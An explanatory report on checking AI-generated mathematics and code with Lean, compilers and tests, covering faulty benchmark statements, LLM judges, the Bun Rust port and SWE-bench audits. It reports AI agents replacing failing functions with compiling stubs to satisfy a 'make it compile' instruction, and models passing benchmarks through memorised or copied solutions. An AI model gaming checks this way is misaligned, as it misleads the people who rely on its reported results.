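Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe 398 of the findings as mechanically certified, but half of these, 199, are axioms declared in ProverBench's files. A prover could cite one of these axioms instead of proving the result. That is a serious flaw in a test, but it doesn't show that the theorem is false or vacuous. The other certified findings include the cases in which a program found a counterexample or proved that the hypotheses contradict each other.

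The full FormalMath set, which has no declared axioms, has 141 certified findings, so the tests prove a defect in at most 2.5% of its statements. The share of unfaithful statements could be much higher, because the programs don't compare a translation with the original problem and so can't detect that half the question is missing. For example, the miniF2F version of one olympiad problem requires a proof of an inequality but omits the instruction to determine when the two sides are equal.

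Some errors were in the original problems before they were translated into Lean. One ProverBench problem gives the solutions of *x*² + *y*² − 1 = 4*xy* by the formula *x* + *u*√3 = (2 + √3)<sup>*n*</sup>, with *u* = *y* − 2*x*. The left side should be *u* + *x*√3, so a faithful translation would be a false theorem. The actual translation adds a second error by omitting the definition of *u*.

The auditors were wrong about their main example of a missing hypothesis, a linear algebra exercise whose Lean version does not require the space to be finite-dimensional. They call that requirement essential, but the more general Lean version is also true, because every subspace of a vector space has a complement, even in infinite dimensions.

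### Which faults raise a prover's score and which lower it

False statements lower scores because every prover fails on them, while statements with contradictory hypotheses or conclusions that are too weak raise scores. One ProofNet exercise is to prove that any group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow *p*-subgroup for some prime *p* that divides 312. The Lean version doesn't require *p* to be prime or to divide 312, so a prover can choose *p* = 1, for which the subgroup has only one element and the claim is trivial.

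A theorem with a missing hypothesis has to hold in more cases, so it is harder to prove or, as with the 997 points, false. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that omissions typically make a problem easier, which is true when the conclusion is missing a requirement.

To measure the effect, the researchers took 20 problems with certified faults from four datasets, corrected the statements by hand, and ran two small provers from 2025 on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the original statements, because none was provable. After correction, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three of the 20 and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. The faults had therefore lowered both provers' scores, but 20 problems are too few to estimate how many points a typical benchmark loses this way. To check for the opposite effect, where faults raise scores, the researchers compared ProofNet with a human-corrected version.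 They report that pass rates fell once the weakened statements were repaired, but they give no figures.

The two effects can partly cancel in an average, but they affect provers differently. If a benchmark of 100 problems has five unprovable statements and five trivial ones, a weak prover that can solve 20% of sound problems would solve 18 of the 90 sound ones and all five trivial ones, scoring 23. A strong prover that can solve 90% would solve 81 and the same five, scoring 86. The faults raise the weak prover's score by three points and lower the strong one's by four, so the gap between them shrinks from 70 points to 63.

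Comparisons between papers are also unreliable because researchers often don't say which version of a benchmark they used. For example, one miniF2F problem is to prove that 2 ∗ 6 = 100, where *a* ∗ *b* is defined as *a*<sup>*b*</sup> + *b*<sup>*a*</sup>. In one version the prover has to apply the definition, but in the version from Harmonic, a company that builds mathematical AI, the statement is just 2⁶ + 6² = 100.

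Benchmark scores can be inflated even when the formal statements are correct. In Lean versions before 4.20, the `apply?` command could combine with another error and cause Lean to silently drop the theorem before the kernel checked it. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug.

### Erdős problem 124

A weak statement can also make an open problem look solved. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a case from a public database of the hundreds of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Aristotle, Harmonic's proving system, found a valid proof of the Lean statement of Problem 124 without human help. Until then, nobody had noticed that this statement was weaker than the question Erdős had meant to ask, and the weaker version had a trivial proof.

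Formalization work on the database revealed other errors of this kind. Problem 56 lacked a hypothesis, and Problem 480 had the condition *m* ≠ 0 instead of *n* ≠ 0.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers can be used to detect bad statements. If a prover finds a trivial proof of a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, that is a good reason to reread the statement. But this only works when the fault makes the problem suspiciously easy. If a translation weakens a hard theorem slightly, the proof may still be long and difficult, so it won't prompt anyone to recheck the statement.

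### How often language models change the meaning

Mohammad and Sheikh sampled 400 outputs from a language model that translates mathematics into Lean and found that 19% of its translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning. They report a rate of 19.4% for 384 translations that two experts labelled independently, with good agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.81).

The 19% is best read as a rough figure for one system. With a sample of 400, chance alone could move the rate by about four percentage points in either direction. More importantly, the paper calls the translator state-of-the-art but does not name it, so nobody can repeat the measurement or tell how the rate compares with that of current models. It is also a workshop paper with some careless figures. For example, the breakdown of its benchmark adds up to 2,132 pairs instead of the stated total of 2,183.

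On harder material the rate appears to be much higher, even with recent models. Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *AIPROVER*, tested 39 systems on 771 research-level theorems, providing the proofs in English and allowing four attempts at each theorem. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, produced Lean code that compiled for 92.2% of the theorems, but it produced a complete proof of a statement with the right meaning for only 41.9%. For OpenAI's agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 97.0% and 34.1%. Adding the researchers' own specialised system to Claude Code raised its figures to 100% and 79.8%.

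Research mathematics is harder to translate partly because Mathlib lacks many of its concepts, so the model has to write the definitions itself. One wrong definition changes the meaning of every statement that uses it. A strict test may also partly explain the low figures. Jana and colleagues had two language models each make two comparisons, one between the translation and a formal version in another system, and one between an English back-translation and the English original. A translation counted as faithful only if it passed all four comparisons. If each comparison wrongly rejected 5% of faithful translations, independently of the others, the test would reject about 19% of them.

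### LLM judges as auditors

Fixed rules cannot compare a Lean statement with its English original, so Ammanamanchi and colleagues tried language models. They collected 92 problems with existing labels from sources such as users' error reports and corrected versions of the benchmarks. For each problem and each of six error types, a model read the English wording, the Lean statement, and a description of the error with a few examples, then decided whether the error was present. This made 552 decisions in total.

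With extended reasoning on, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the labelled errors, but only 24% of its flags were right. The published rates imply that about 84 of the 552 decisions concerned a real error. GPT-5.2 caught about 77 of these and raised about 243 false alarms on the other 468. If an accepted statement counts as a positive, its false positive rate was 9% and its false negative rate was about 52%.

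When GPT-5.2 found no error, it was right about 97% of the time, which is less impressive given that accepting every case would have been right 85% of the time. The judge could still save some work as a first screen, but a person who rechecked only the cases it flagged would have to review 58% of all cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised fewer false alarms but missed more errors, with a false positive rate of 13% and a false negative rate of roughly 35%.

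If the judge flagged a faulty statement but named the wrong type of error, the test counted the flag as a false alarm. This is harsh, since the type doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know which statements to reread. Both models were best at detecting wrong definitions and missing or extra conditions, and both did poorly on errors in the logic of the translation, such as contradictory premises or a different goal. Logic errors were Claude Sonnet 4.5's weakest type, while GPT-5.2 did even worse on faults in the original English problem than on logic errors.

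Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALRX*, report results on a different test, ConsistencyCheck, in which experts had labelled whole statements from miniF2F and ProofNet as faithful or not. The published figures appear to count unfaithful statements as positives, and converting them gives the following rates:

| Judge | Unfaithful statements accepted | Faithful statements rejected |
|---|---|---|
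| GPT-5.2 | 13% | about 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51% | about 2% |

GPT-5.2 rejects more faithful translations and Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepts more unfaithful ones, so the choice between them depends on which error is worse. If a translator changes the meaning 19% of the time and these error rates carry over, 11% of the translations that Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepts would be unfaithful. With GPT-5.2 the share would drop to 5%, but it would reject more than a third of the faithful translations.

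Training a judge for the task has helped less than one might expect. Wang and colleagues trained a small model on tens of thousands of statements into which Claude Sonnet 4 had inserted errors. The model accepted 16% of the unfaithful statements in a new set with inserted errors and 35% of those in ConsistencyCheck, where the errors had occurred naturally.

### Other ways to test faithfulness

Mohammad and Sheikh propose giving Lean more of the work. A language model reads the English theorem and writes probes, which are related statements, each with a prediction of whether it should follow from the theorem. A model translates the probes into Lean, and Lean tries to establish which of them follow from the formal statement. For instance, the existence of a maximum would not follow from the faulty version of the extreme value theorem. Some probes test the reverse, whether the formal statement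 follows from them, because a statement that is too strong still has all the expected consequences.

They compared this with simpler methods on statements that they had damaged by fixed rules, for example by dropping a hypothesis. They set the methods to reject about 3% of faithful statements (2% for type checking), which makes the shares of unfaithful statements accepted comparable:

| Method | Unfaithful statements accepted | What a language model does |
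|---|---|---|
| Check that the statement compiles | 89% | Nothing |
| Measure word overlap with a reference statement | 70% | Nothing |
| Check that Lean can prove the statement | 59% | Nothing |
| Translate back into English and compare | 41% | Translates the statement |
| Ask an LLM judge | 37% | Decides |
| Test probes in Lean | 10% | Writes and translates the probes |

The probes did best by a wide margin. On the 384 naturally occurring translations, they also agreed with the experts better than an LLM judge did, with a kappa of 0.77 against 0.58. But the method depends on a language model's predictions, and if the model misinterprets the theorem, Lean will test the wrong predictions. The statements also came from Mathlib, which already contains proofs of the originals, so the predictions were probably easier to test in Lean than they would be for new mathematics.

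In one of the paper's own examples, the probes missed a serious error. The theorem was that a group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective, meaning that a structure-preserving map that sends only the identity to the identity never sends two different elements to the same place. The translator replaced groups with monoids, whose elements need not have inverses. The theorem is false for monoids, because mapping each word to its length sends only the empty word to zero, yet "a" and "b" both have length one. Mohammad and Sheikh treat the substitution as a difference of convention. A separate comparison of the types in the statement did catch it.

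If a theorem already has a trusted formal version, a new translation can be checked against that reference without a language model. BEq+, a method that Jana and colleagues used in training their system, tries to prove in Lean that the new statement and the reference imply each other. If both proofs succeed, the two are equivalent. If either attempt fails, they may still be equivalent, because the automatic search may have missed a proof. According to Wang and colleagues, such comparisons rarely accept a wrong translation but reject many right ones. They are useful for training and testing translators, but somebody translating a new theorem has no reference to compare it with.

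For new theorems, the alternative to a language model is a human reader, and software can reduce how much that person has to read. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) describes a tool that starts from a theorem and lists the definitions that can affect its meaning. It leaves out everything that only the proof uses, because Lean's kernel checks the proof. In a project on Brownian motion, the main theorem depended on 227 items outside Mathlib and Lean's standard library, and a reader needed to examine only 14 of them. In a cryptography project made up mostly of definitions, the tool reduced the number of items to examine by an average of only 27%. The tool uses a fixed algorithm and leaves all judgement of meaning to the reader. Yanahama and Sannai counted items but did not measure how long readers took or how many errors they found.

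People can also agree on the formal statement before anyone has a proof, so that neither the prover nor its developers can adjust the statement to suit the proof. *Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026) reports that this happened in July 2026, when Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a question about polynomial maps that had been open since 1939. Within hours, Lean and Isabelle had both confirmed the counterexample against a version of the conjecture registered in advance.

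## Compilers, type checkers and program proofs in two software projects

Every new theorem needs its own formal statement, and whoever writes the statement can get it wrong. A compiler avoids this problem because it checks every program against the same rules, which the language's designers chose in advance. But those rules cannot describe what a particular program is meant to do, so checking that again requires a specification and a proof.

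In 2026 AI agents used these checks in two software projects. In one, they translated Bun, a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust, and checked the result with the Rust compiler and Bun's existing tests. In the other, they wrote a data compression library called lean-zip and proved in Lean that decompressing compressed data restores the original.

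### What Rust's rules exclude

Zig leaves memory management to the programmer. A program requests memory, uses it, and must then free it exactly once. If it keeps using memory after freeing it (a use-after-free), it may read or overwrite data that now belongs to something else. Freeing memory twice can do similar damage, and never freeing it is a leak. Bun is unusually prone to these mistakes because JavaScript frees memory automatically, Zig does not, and values constantly pass between the two. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner lists 13 bugs his team fixed in the last Zig version, nearly all of them memory errors. For example, resetting a compression stream while another thread was still writing to it could crash the program. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the success of a project that used Anthropic's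 model.

In Rust, every value has one owner, and the program frees the value automatically when the owner goes out of scope. Code can pass ownership on or lend the value out, but the compiler checks that nothing uses the value after its owner has given it up. It rejects this program because of the third line:

```
let numbers = vec![3, 1, 2];
drop(numbers);              // frees the list
println!("{:?}", numbers);  // error: the list is gone
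```

The compiler also rejects code that could change a value while another part of the program is relying on it. Together, these rules prevent use-after-free errors, double frees and data races (where one thread changes memory that another is using) in ordinary Rust code. The compiler's guarantee covers every run of the program, whereas a test finds such a bug only if it triggers it.

The Rust compiler accepts programs with other errors. Automatic freeing makes memory leaks rarer, but the rules don't forbid them. The compiler usually can't tell whether a program will try to read the tenth item of a nine-item list, so Rust checks while the program runs and, if that happens, stops it with an error called a panic. This is safer than reading whatever comes next in memory, but the user still sees a crash. The compiler would also accept the sorting function that drops repeated numbers.

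The compiler also can't check some operations at all, such as following a pointer received from a C library. Rust allows these only inside blocks marked `unsafe`, where the programmer is responsible for keeping to the rules. Bun needs many such blocks because it embeds several C and C++ libraries, including Safari's JavaScript engine.

### What the compiler, the reviewers and the tests caught

The Zig version of Bun had 535,496 lines of code in 1,448 files. Sumner first spent about three hours with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, working out how to express Zig patterns in Rust. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at once, in about 50 automated workflows that he supervised, and the port took 11 days in May. He puts the cost at about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices and estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. He asked for a nearly literal translation, which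 is easier to compare with the original than idiomatic Rust would be.

Once the agents had sorted out how the first draft's roughly 100 parts depended on each other, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. Many of the fixes that Sumner displays added functions that nobody had ported yet or connected one part of the program to another. He doesn't report how many of the errors would have become memory bugs, so the total doesn't show how many bugs Rust's rules prevented.

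When Sumner told the agents to get every part to compile, they replaced functions that contained errors with stubs, which do nothing useful but compile because they have the right types. Unlike Lean's `sorry`, which shows up in the list of axioms, a stub leaves no such trace. Sumner says the agents stopped doing this a few hours after he changed the reviewers' instructions.

The reviewers were LLM judges. At least two other copies of Claude examined each change without seeing the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Sumner shows three bugs they caught in code that compiled. In one, the new code asked a C library to close a connection, which the library does a moment later before freeing the memory involved. Rust's automatic cleanup would already have freed that memory, so the library would have used freed memory and then freed it again. Rust is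 supposed to prevent these errors, but the compiler missed them because the later use happened in C. Sumner gives no figures for missed bugs or false alarms, so the reviewers' error rates are unknown.

Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, so the same tests could run on both the original and the Rust version. The Linux suite has 60,624 tests in 4,174 files, which make about 1.4 million individual checks. When the Rust version first ran on the project's test servers, tests failed in 972 files, nearly a quarter of the suite, even though the code compiled and the agents had already been fixing failures on a local machine. Two days later 23 files were still failing, and on 14 May the whole suite passed on all six platforms. Sumner says that nobody skipped or deleted a test and that he checked by hand that the tests were running.

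Some of these failures were false negatives. One test gives Bun a configuration file nested 25,000 levels deep and expects an error. The Rust version needed less memory for each level, so it read the file successfully and failed the test.

### The faults that passed

By 8 July, when Sumner published his account, the team knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version and broke in the Rust one. It had fixed all of them. He explains four, and in each case the faulty code compiled and had passed the test suite. Most of the 19, he writes, came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Slightly simplified, one such line was

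```
debug_assert!(graph.insert_stale(file) == expected);
```

One line of the program adds a file to a record of files to reload and checks the result, all inside an assertion. In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program adds the file every time. In Rust, `debug_assert!` is removed from the optimised builds that users receive, along with the step that adds the file. Live reloading of some web pages therefore broke for users but worked in the developers' debug builds. Both versions of the line are well typed, and Rust allows a necessary step inside an assertion.

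A second fault affected text stored in two-byte units. The Zig code ignored a leftover byte at the end, but the replacement Rust function panicked on it. A third fault made Bun print the package name "oxfmt" as "oxfmtr".

The fourth began when an agent set a block size to 64 as a placeholder, with a comment that a later stage should supply the real value, and nobody did. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that some real projects exceeded. It also exposed an off-by-one error that the agents had copied from the Zig code. Rust's run-time check stopped the program when the error occurred. The Zig version would have written past the end of a list on Linux and macOS, where Bun's developers had switched such checks off for speed.

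Andrew Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, asks why a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be good enough for a million lines of new code. Kelley created Zig and is on bad terms with Sumner, but the question is a good one. Bun no longer depends on the tests alone to catch memory errors, because the compiler now excludes most of them outside `unsafe` blocks. It still depends on the tests and the reviewing agents to catch changes in behaviour, and both missed the 19 regressions. Kelley calls the code unreviewed. Sumner replies in effect that two agents reviewed every line and that he compared much of the Rust with the Zig himself, though one person can hardly have read all of it closely in 11 days. The Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, concludes that a port like this needs an extremely robust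 test suite and an engineer who knows the code very well.

The port also removed bugs. Sumner counts 128 that occur in the last Zig version but not in the new one. The database company Prisma, which uses Bun commercially, ran the same script on both versions to reproduce a reported memory leak. The Zig version's memory use passed 900 megabytes after about 96 rounds and kept growing until the system killed it. A preview of the Rust version stayed at or below roughly 118 megabytes for 4,096 rounds.

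It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from Rust's rules, because around the same time Bun's developers also improved their leak detection, ran 11 rounds of AI security review, and began testing every parser continuously with generated inputs. Kelley argues that bugs disappear mainly when developers spend time on them, and the before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of that time from the effect of changing languages.

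All 19 regressions were found before the first stable release, but many people had already used the preview. In July, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Code was running the Rust version, apparently on millions of devices. He dates the stable release to 20 August.

Later faults are harder to attribute. The notes for Bun 1.4.2 describe two regressions that version 1.4.1 introduced, so the port did not cause them. They also describe a Linux bug in which Bun could close the same file descriptor twice, but don't state whether it came from the port. A descriptor is the number by which the operating system identifies an open file, and the system reuses these numbers, so the second attempt could close an unrelated file. The bug closely resembles a double free, but Rust's ownership rules don't prevent it if a program stores the descriptor as an ordinary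 integer, because code may copy integers freely.

### How much of Bun the compiler checks

A week after the port was finished, Bun's AI-generated *Rust codebase audit* (2026) counted 13,365 `unsafe` blocks and estimated that safe code could replace about 9,300 of them. In July, Sumner said that about 4% of the Rust code was inside `unsafe` blocks.

That percentage understates the risk, because an error in an `unsafe` block can corrupt memory that safe code uses later. The audit also found functions declared safe that ordinary code could call in a way that caused undefined behaviour, after which the language guarantees nothing about what the program does. The compiler does not check whether a function is correctly labelled as safe or `unsafe`, so if a programmer wrongly declares one safe, the compiler accepts every call to it, including calls that corrupt memory. The audit recommended repairing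 these functions first, even though this would not reduce the number of `unsafe` blocks.

Testing can find such functions but can't rule them out. Bun's developers run part of the code in Miri, a tool from the Rust project that detects undefined behaviour while a program runs. According to Miri's documentation, code is sound if it never causes undefined behaviour, whatever safe code calls it, and Miri cannot establish that code is sound. A clean run covers only one execution of one way of using the code. To know that a function containing `unsafe` code is sound, somebody has to reason correctly about every possible call or write a proof.

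### What the lean-zip proofs cover

With lean-zip, ten agents did write proofs. The library reimplements zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean, which is a programming language as well as a proof assistant. Kiran Gopinathan (2026), in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, quotes one of its main theorems. With shortened names, it is

```
theorem roundtrip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
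    (hsize : data.size < 1024 * 1024 * 1024) :
  decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

For any data smaller than one gigabyte and any compression setting, compressing the data and then decompressing the result succeeds and gives back the original.

However, the theorem does not require the output to be smaller or to follow the zlib format, so `compress` and `decompress` functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy it. The library has further proofs about the compression method itself, so lean-zip does not take this shortcut. But when agents choose the theorems they prove, a person still has to read those theorems. Bun's agents filled in stubs when told to make the code compile, and agents told to finish a proof could take a similar shortcut by choosing a weak theorem.

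The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip's own `compress` function produced. An attacker would send something else.

### Two faults outside the proofs

In April 2026, Gopinathan had a Claude agent test lean-zip by fuzzing, in which software generates huge numbers of altered inputs and records which ones crash the program. He first removed the theorems, the documentation and an alternative version that called the original C library, because he thought the agent might give up early if it knew the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, using tools that detect memory errors, and also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on known attacks on zlib. In more than 105 million runs, it found no memory errors in the Lean code, but it found two faults elsewhere.

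The first was in the Lean runtime, the C and C++ support code that every compiled Lean program needs for tasks such as reserving memory. When reserving space for an array, the runtime took the requested size and added a small amount for bookkeeping. A computer stores a size in a fixed number of bits, so a sum that is too large wraps around to a small number, as an old car's odometer goes from 99,999 back to 0. The runtime then reserved far too little memory, and the program could write past the end of it. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 until then. A fix was awaiting approval when Gopinathan published.

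Lean's kernel was not involved, and the theorem remained true. In Lean's logic, `compress` is a mathematical function, an array has whatever length the program gives it, and memory never runs out. The proofs apply to a running program only if the compiler and runtime make the machine behave as the logic describes. The compiler, runtime, operating system and hardware belong to the trusted computing base, which is everything that has to work correctly for a proof to apply in practice. The independent proof checkers used for the Riemann hypothesis would not help here, because they check proofs, and the proofs were valid.

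The second fault was in lean-zip's own code, in the module that opens archives. The module used a size stated in the archive without checking it against the actual size of the file, so an archive with a false size could make the program request more memory than the machine had and crash. The `unzip` program does check this. Gopinathan's explanation is that the agents had proved nothing about this module.

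A proof about the module might not have exposed the fault. The natural theorem would be that the module extracts the right files from every valid archive, and a program that crashes on invalid archives can satisfy that. Even a theorem about invalid archives could miss the crash, because Lean's logic has no memory limit. To catch the crash, whoever wrote the specification would have to think to include an explicit limit on how much memory the module may request.

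The 105 million runs are good evidence that the compiled Lean code handles memory safely, but that safety comes at least partly from the language, as in Rust, rather than from the theorems about compression. The agent, which did not know about the proofs, attributed it to Lean's type system. The theorem is better evidence that lean-zip returns the right data. The runs are much weaker evidence of this than of memory safety, because the tools mainly checked for crashes and memory errors, and a program can return wrong data without either.

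### Whether the faults count against the proofs

Several programmers objected to the title of Gopinathan's post. They argued that Lean had proved specific statements about specific functions, and that neither fault contradicts them. The proofs will still hold, unchanged, once somebody repairs the runtime and the archive module. Gopinathan agrees that both faults were outside what the proofs cover. He finds it more remarkable that the Lean code had no memory errors.

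He was disputing a broader claim. By his account, the announcement of lean-zip presented the library as verified from end to end and free of implementation bugs. People who install the program run the archive module and the runtime along with the verified functions, and a crash in any of them crashes the program.

Both sides are right because they count different errors. Lean produced no false positive if a correct program is one that satisfies the theorems. But if a correct program is one that can safely open a file from an untrusted source, anyone who took the proofs as a guarantee accepted a faulty program. Most users care about the second definition, and the announcement, as Gopinathan reports it, gave them reason to apply it.

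The same pattern appeared earlier with CompCert, a C compiler whose developers proved that its main stages preserve the meaning of the programs they translate. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. According to Gopinathan, they found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation stages but did find some in its front end, which first reads the source code and had no proof at the time.

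## Unit tests as the checker: SWE-bench

Few AI-written programs come with proofs like lean-zip's. Developers usually rely on tests, and so do researchers who compare how well AI models program. From 2024 until early 2026, AI companies routinely reported their models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, which uses tests to check models' solutions to 500 problems from real software projects.

SWE-bench dates from 2023 and draws on 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or change request) that the project's developers have already resolved. The model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), a script then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. The first set fails on the old code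 and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second already passes on the old code, and running it again checks that the patch has not broken the features they cover. The patch counts as correct only if it passes every test in both sets.

The project's developers wrote these tests to check their own fix, the reference patch, and had no reason to anticipate every other correct solution or every incorrect one.

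### A wrong patch accepted and a right one rejected

One task comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The issue asks Django to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, a named piece of text that the operating system hands to programs. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, compare the reference patch with one from an AI agent. Slightly simplified, the difference is

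```
env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)   # reference patch
env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd        # agent's patch
```

The original test uses the password "secret", and both versions pass. If a user's settings contain the password as a number, such as 12345, the agent's version crashes because environment variables must be text. Rust's compiler would have rejected the mismatch, but Python raises an error only when the line runs. Yu and colleagues found 25 patches that passed the tests despite this fault.

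A task from pylint, a tool that analyses Python code, has the opposite problem. The task is to produce diagrams that show the types programmers have declared in their code. The reference patch added a function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import that function by name, although that name does not appear in the issue. A correct patch that gives its function another name therefore fails, because the tests cannot import `get_annotation`.

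### What OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI had already tried to remove such problems in 2024, when it had three software engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and kept the 500 that make up SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tests were limiting the scores.

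OpenAI selected the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of the flawed problems, the tests required a particular implementation, as in the pylint task. In another 26, the tests checked features that the description did not mention. For example, one reference patch fixed three separate issues with a function in a mathematics library, and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one. The remaining seven problems had miscellaneous flaws.

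The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which were ones that models often failed. Tests that reject correct patches cause models to fail, so such tests are more common in this group than in the full set of 500. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* and say that a rate for the whole set would require a representative sample. The audit found 82 flawed problems, so at least 16% of the full set is flawed, well above the 5% to 10% that the research organisation Epoch AI had estimated. Tests that accept wrong patches are likely to be among the other 362 problems, because weak tests make a problem look easy.

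OpenAI chose the sample and ran the review itself, and it sells models that the benchmark ranks, so it looks better if the remaining failures are the benchmark's fault. But it was criticising a benchmark it had helped to create, and it published worked examples that anyone can check against the public code.

Strict tests can also reward a model for memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue did not specify. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from Django's release history. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

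### SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, is harder. Its public set has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best score on this set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Pro too, and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and only those were reviewed more closely. AI agents, supervised by a researcher who made the final decision, judged 200 tasks to be broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of tasks are broken. Unlike the 59.4%, this figure refers to the whole public set, but it would be too low if the filter missed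 many broken tasks.

Most of the faults made tasks unfairly hard, because the tests were too strict or the descriptions omitted requirements or pointed to the wrong behaviour. The agents found that in 4.1% of the benchmark the main problem was tests that covered too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. The engineers put this figure at 9.4%.

Models passed some of the broken tasks. A model that scores 80.3% fails 144 of the 731 tasks, so even by the lower count of broken tasks, it must have passed at least 56 of them. Weak tests account for only about 30 of these. In the rest, the model presumably guessed what the tests required or already had that information. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects'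 records of past changes.

### How many passing patches are wrong

Researchers have to re-examine patches that passed the tests to find the wrong ones. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) did this by hand for 251 patches that an early GPT-4 agent had written for the original SWE-bench. According to *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), 12.75% of these patches were incorrect, and 32.67% solved issues whose text already contained the solution, which is a separate flaw in the benchmark.

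Some wrong patches pass because SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their repair, not the project's other tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports running all of each project's tests on 877 passing patches from three AI systems. Of these, 68 (7.8%) failed a test that the reference patch passed. One of the 68 rewrote a function that encodes data, and the project's existing decoding function apparently could not read the result.

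The same researchers generated new tests to compare each patch with the reference patch and found suspicious differences in 260 of the 877. A difference isn't necessarily an error, because an issue often leaves some behaviour unspecified. Wu and colleagues report that manual inspection of 77 of these patches found 22 incorrect and 4 correct, while the other 51 remained uncertain.

In a much larger check, Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 write extra tests for all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 first wrote tests for lines of code that the original tests missed, then wrote plausible but wrong patches and added tests to catch them. The researchers ran the new tests on 11,041 patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents that had passed the original tests, and 2,184 of the patches (19.8%) failed. The leading agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it fell to fifth place.

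Yu and colleagues call all the rejected patches incorrect, but some of the new tests may be too strict. In 53 of the 500 problems, they found tests that required details of the reference patch, and removed or rewrote those tests. Leaving out those problems reduces the rejections to 1,683, or 15.2% of the passing patches. Even the password example is debatable, because the new test covers numeric passwords, which the issue, as they summarise it, does not mention. They examined 100 rejected patches and assigned an error type to every one, but they were checking their own tests.

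These percentages reflect precision, and the tests' false positive rate can be much higher. The leading agent passed the original tests on 394 of the 500 problems, and the new tests rejected 83 of those patches. If those 83 were wrong and the original tests were right to reject the other 106 patches, the original tests accepted 83 of the agent's 189 wrong patches. Their false positive rate would then be 44%, even though 79% of the patches they accepted would be right.

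### What project maintainers would merge

A patch can solve the issue and still be unacceptable to the project's maintainers, for instance because it is badly written or ignores the project's conventions. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review patches as they normally would and decide whether to merge them into the project.

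The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, without being told which patches were human-written. Their projects had merged all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them this time. METR treats this figure as a measure of how inconsistent such decisions are and divides the AI acceptance rates by it.

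After this adjustment, the models' average score was still 24 percentage points lower than their test score. METR concludes that roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged. The unadjusted figures imply that the maintainers accepted about 38% of the passing AI patches, compared with 68% of the human ones.

The adjustment makes a large difference but rests on only 47 patches. With a sample this small, the maintainers' true acceptance rate for human patches could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars do not include this uncertainty. The comparison also favours the human patches, because people could revise them after reviewer feedback, while each model had one attempt. METR therefore does not claim that the models cannot write acceptable patches.

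Nor does the result mean that half of the passing patches are wrong. The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection:

- the patch does not solve the issue or has bugs of its own;
- it breaks other code;
- its code quality is too low.

Only the first two reasons are errors in the sense used for the tests. A patch that a maintainer rejects for its style may still be a true positive, because SWE-bench isn't meant to measure style. All three reasons occurred, in proportions that varied between models. For example, Claude 4 Opus passed maintainer review only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures concerned only code quality. GPT-5's code quality was clearly worse than that of the Claude models. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so the rates may differ for current models.

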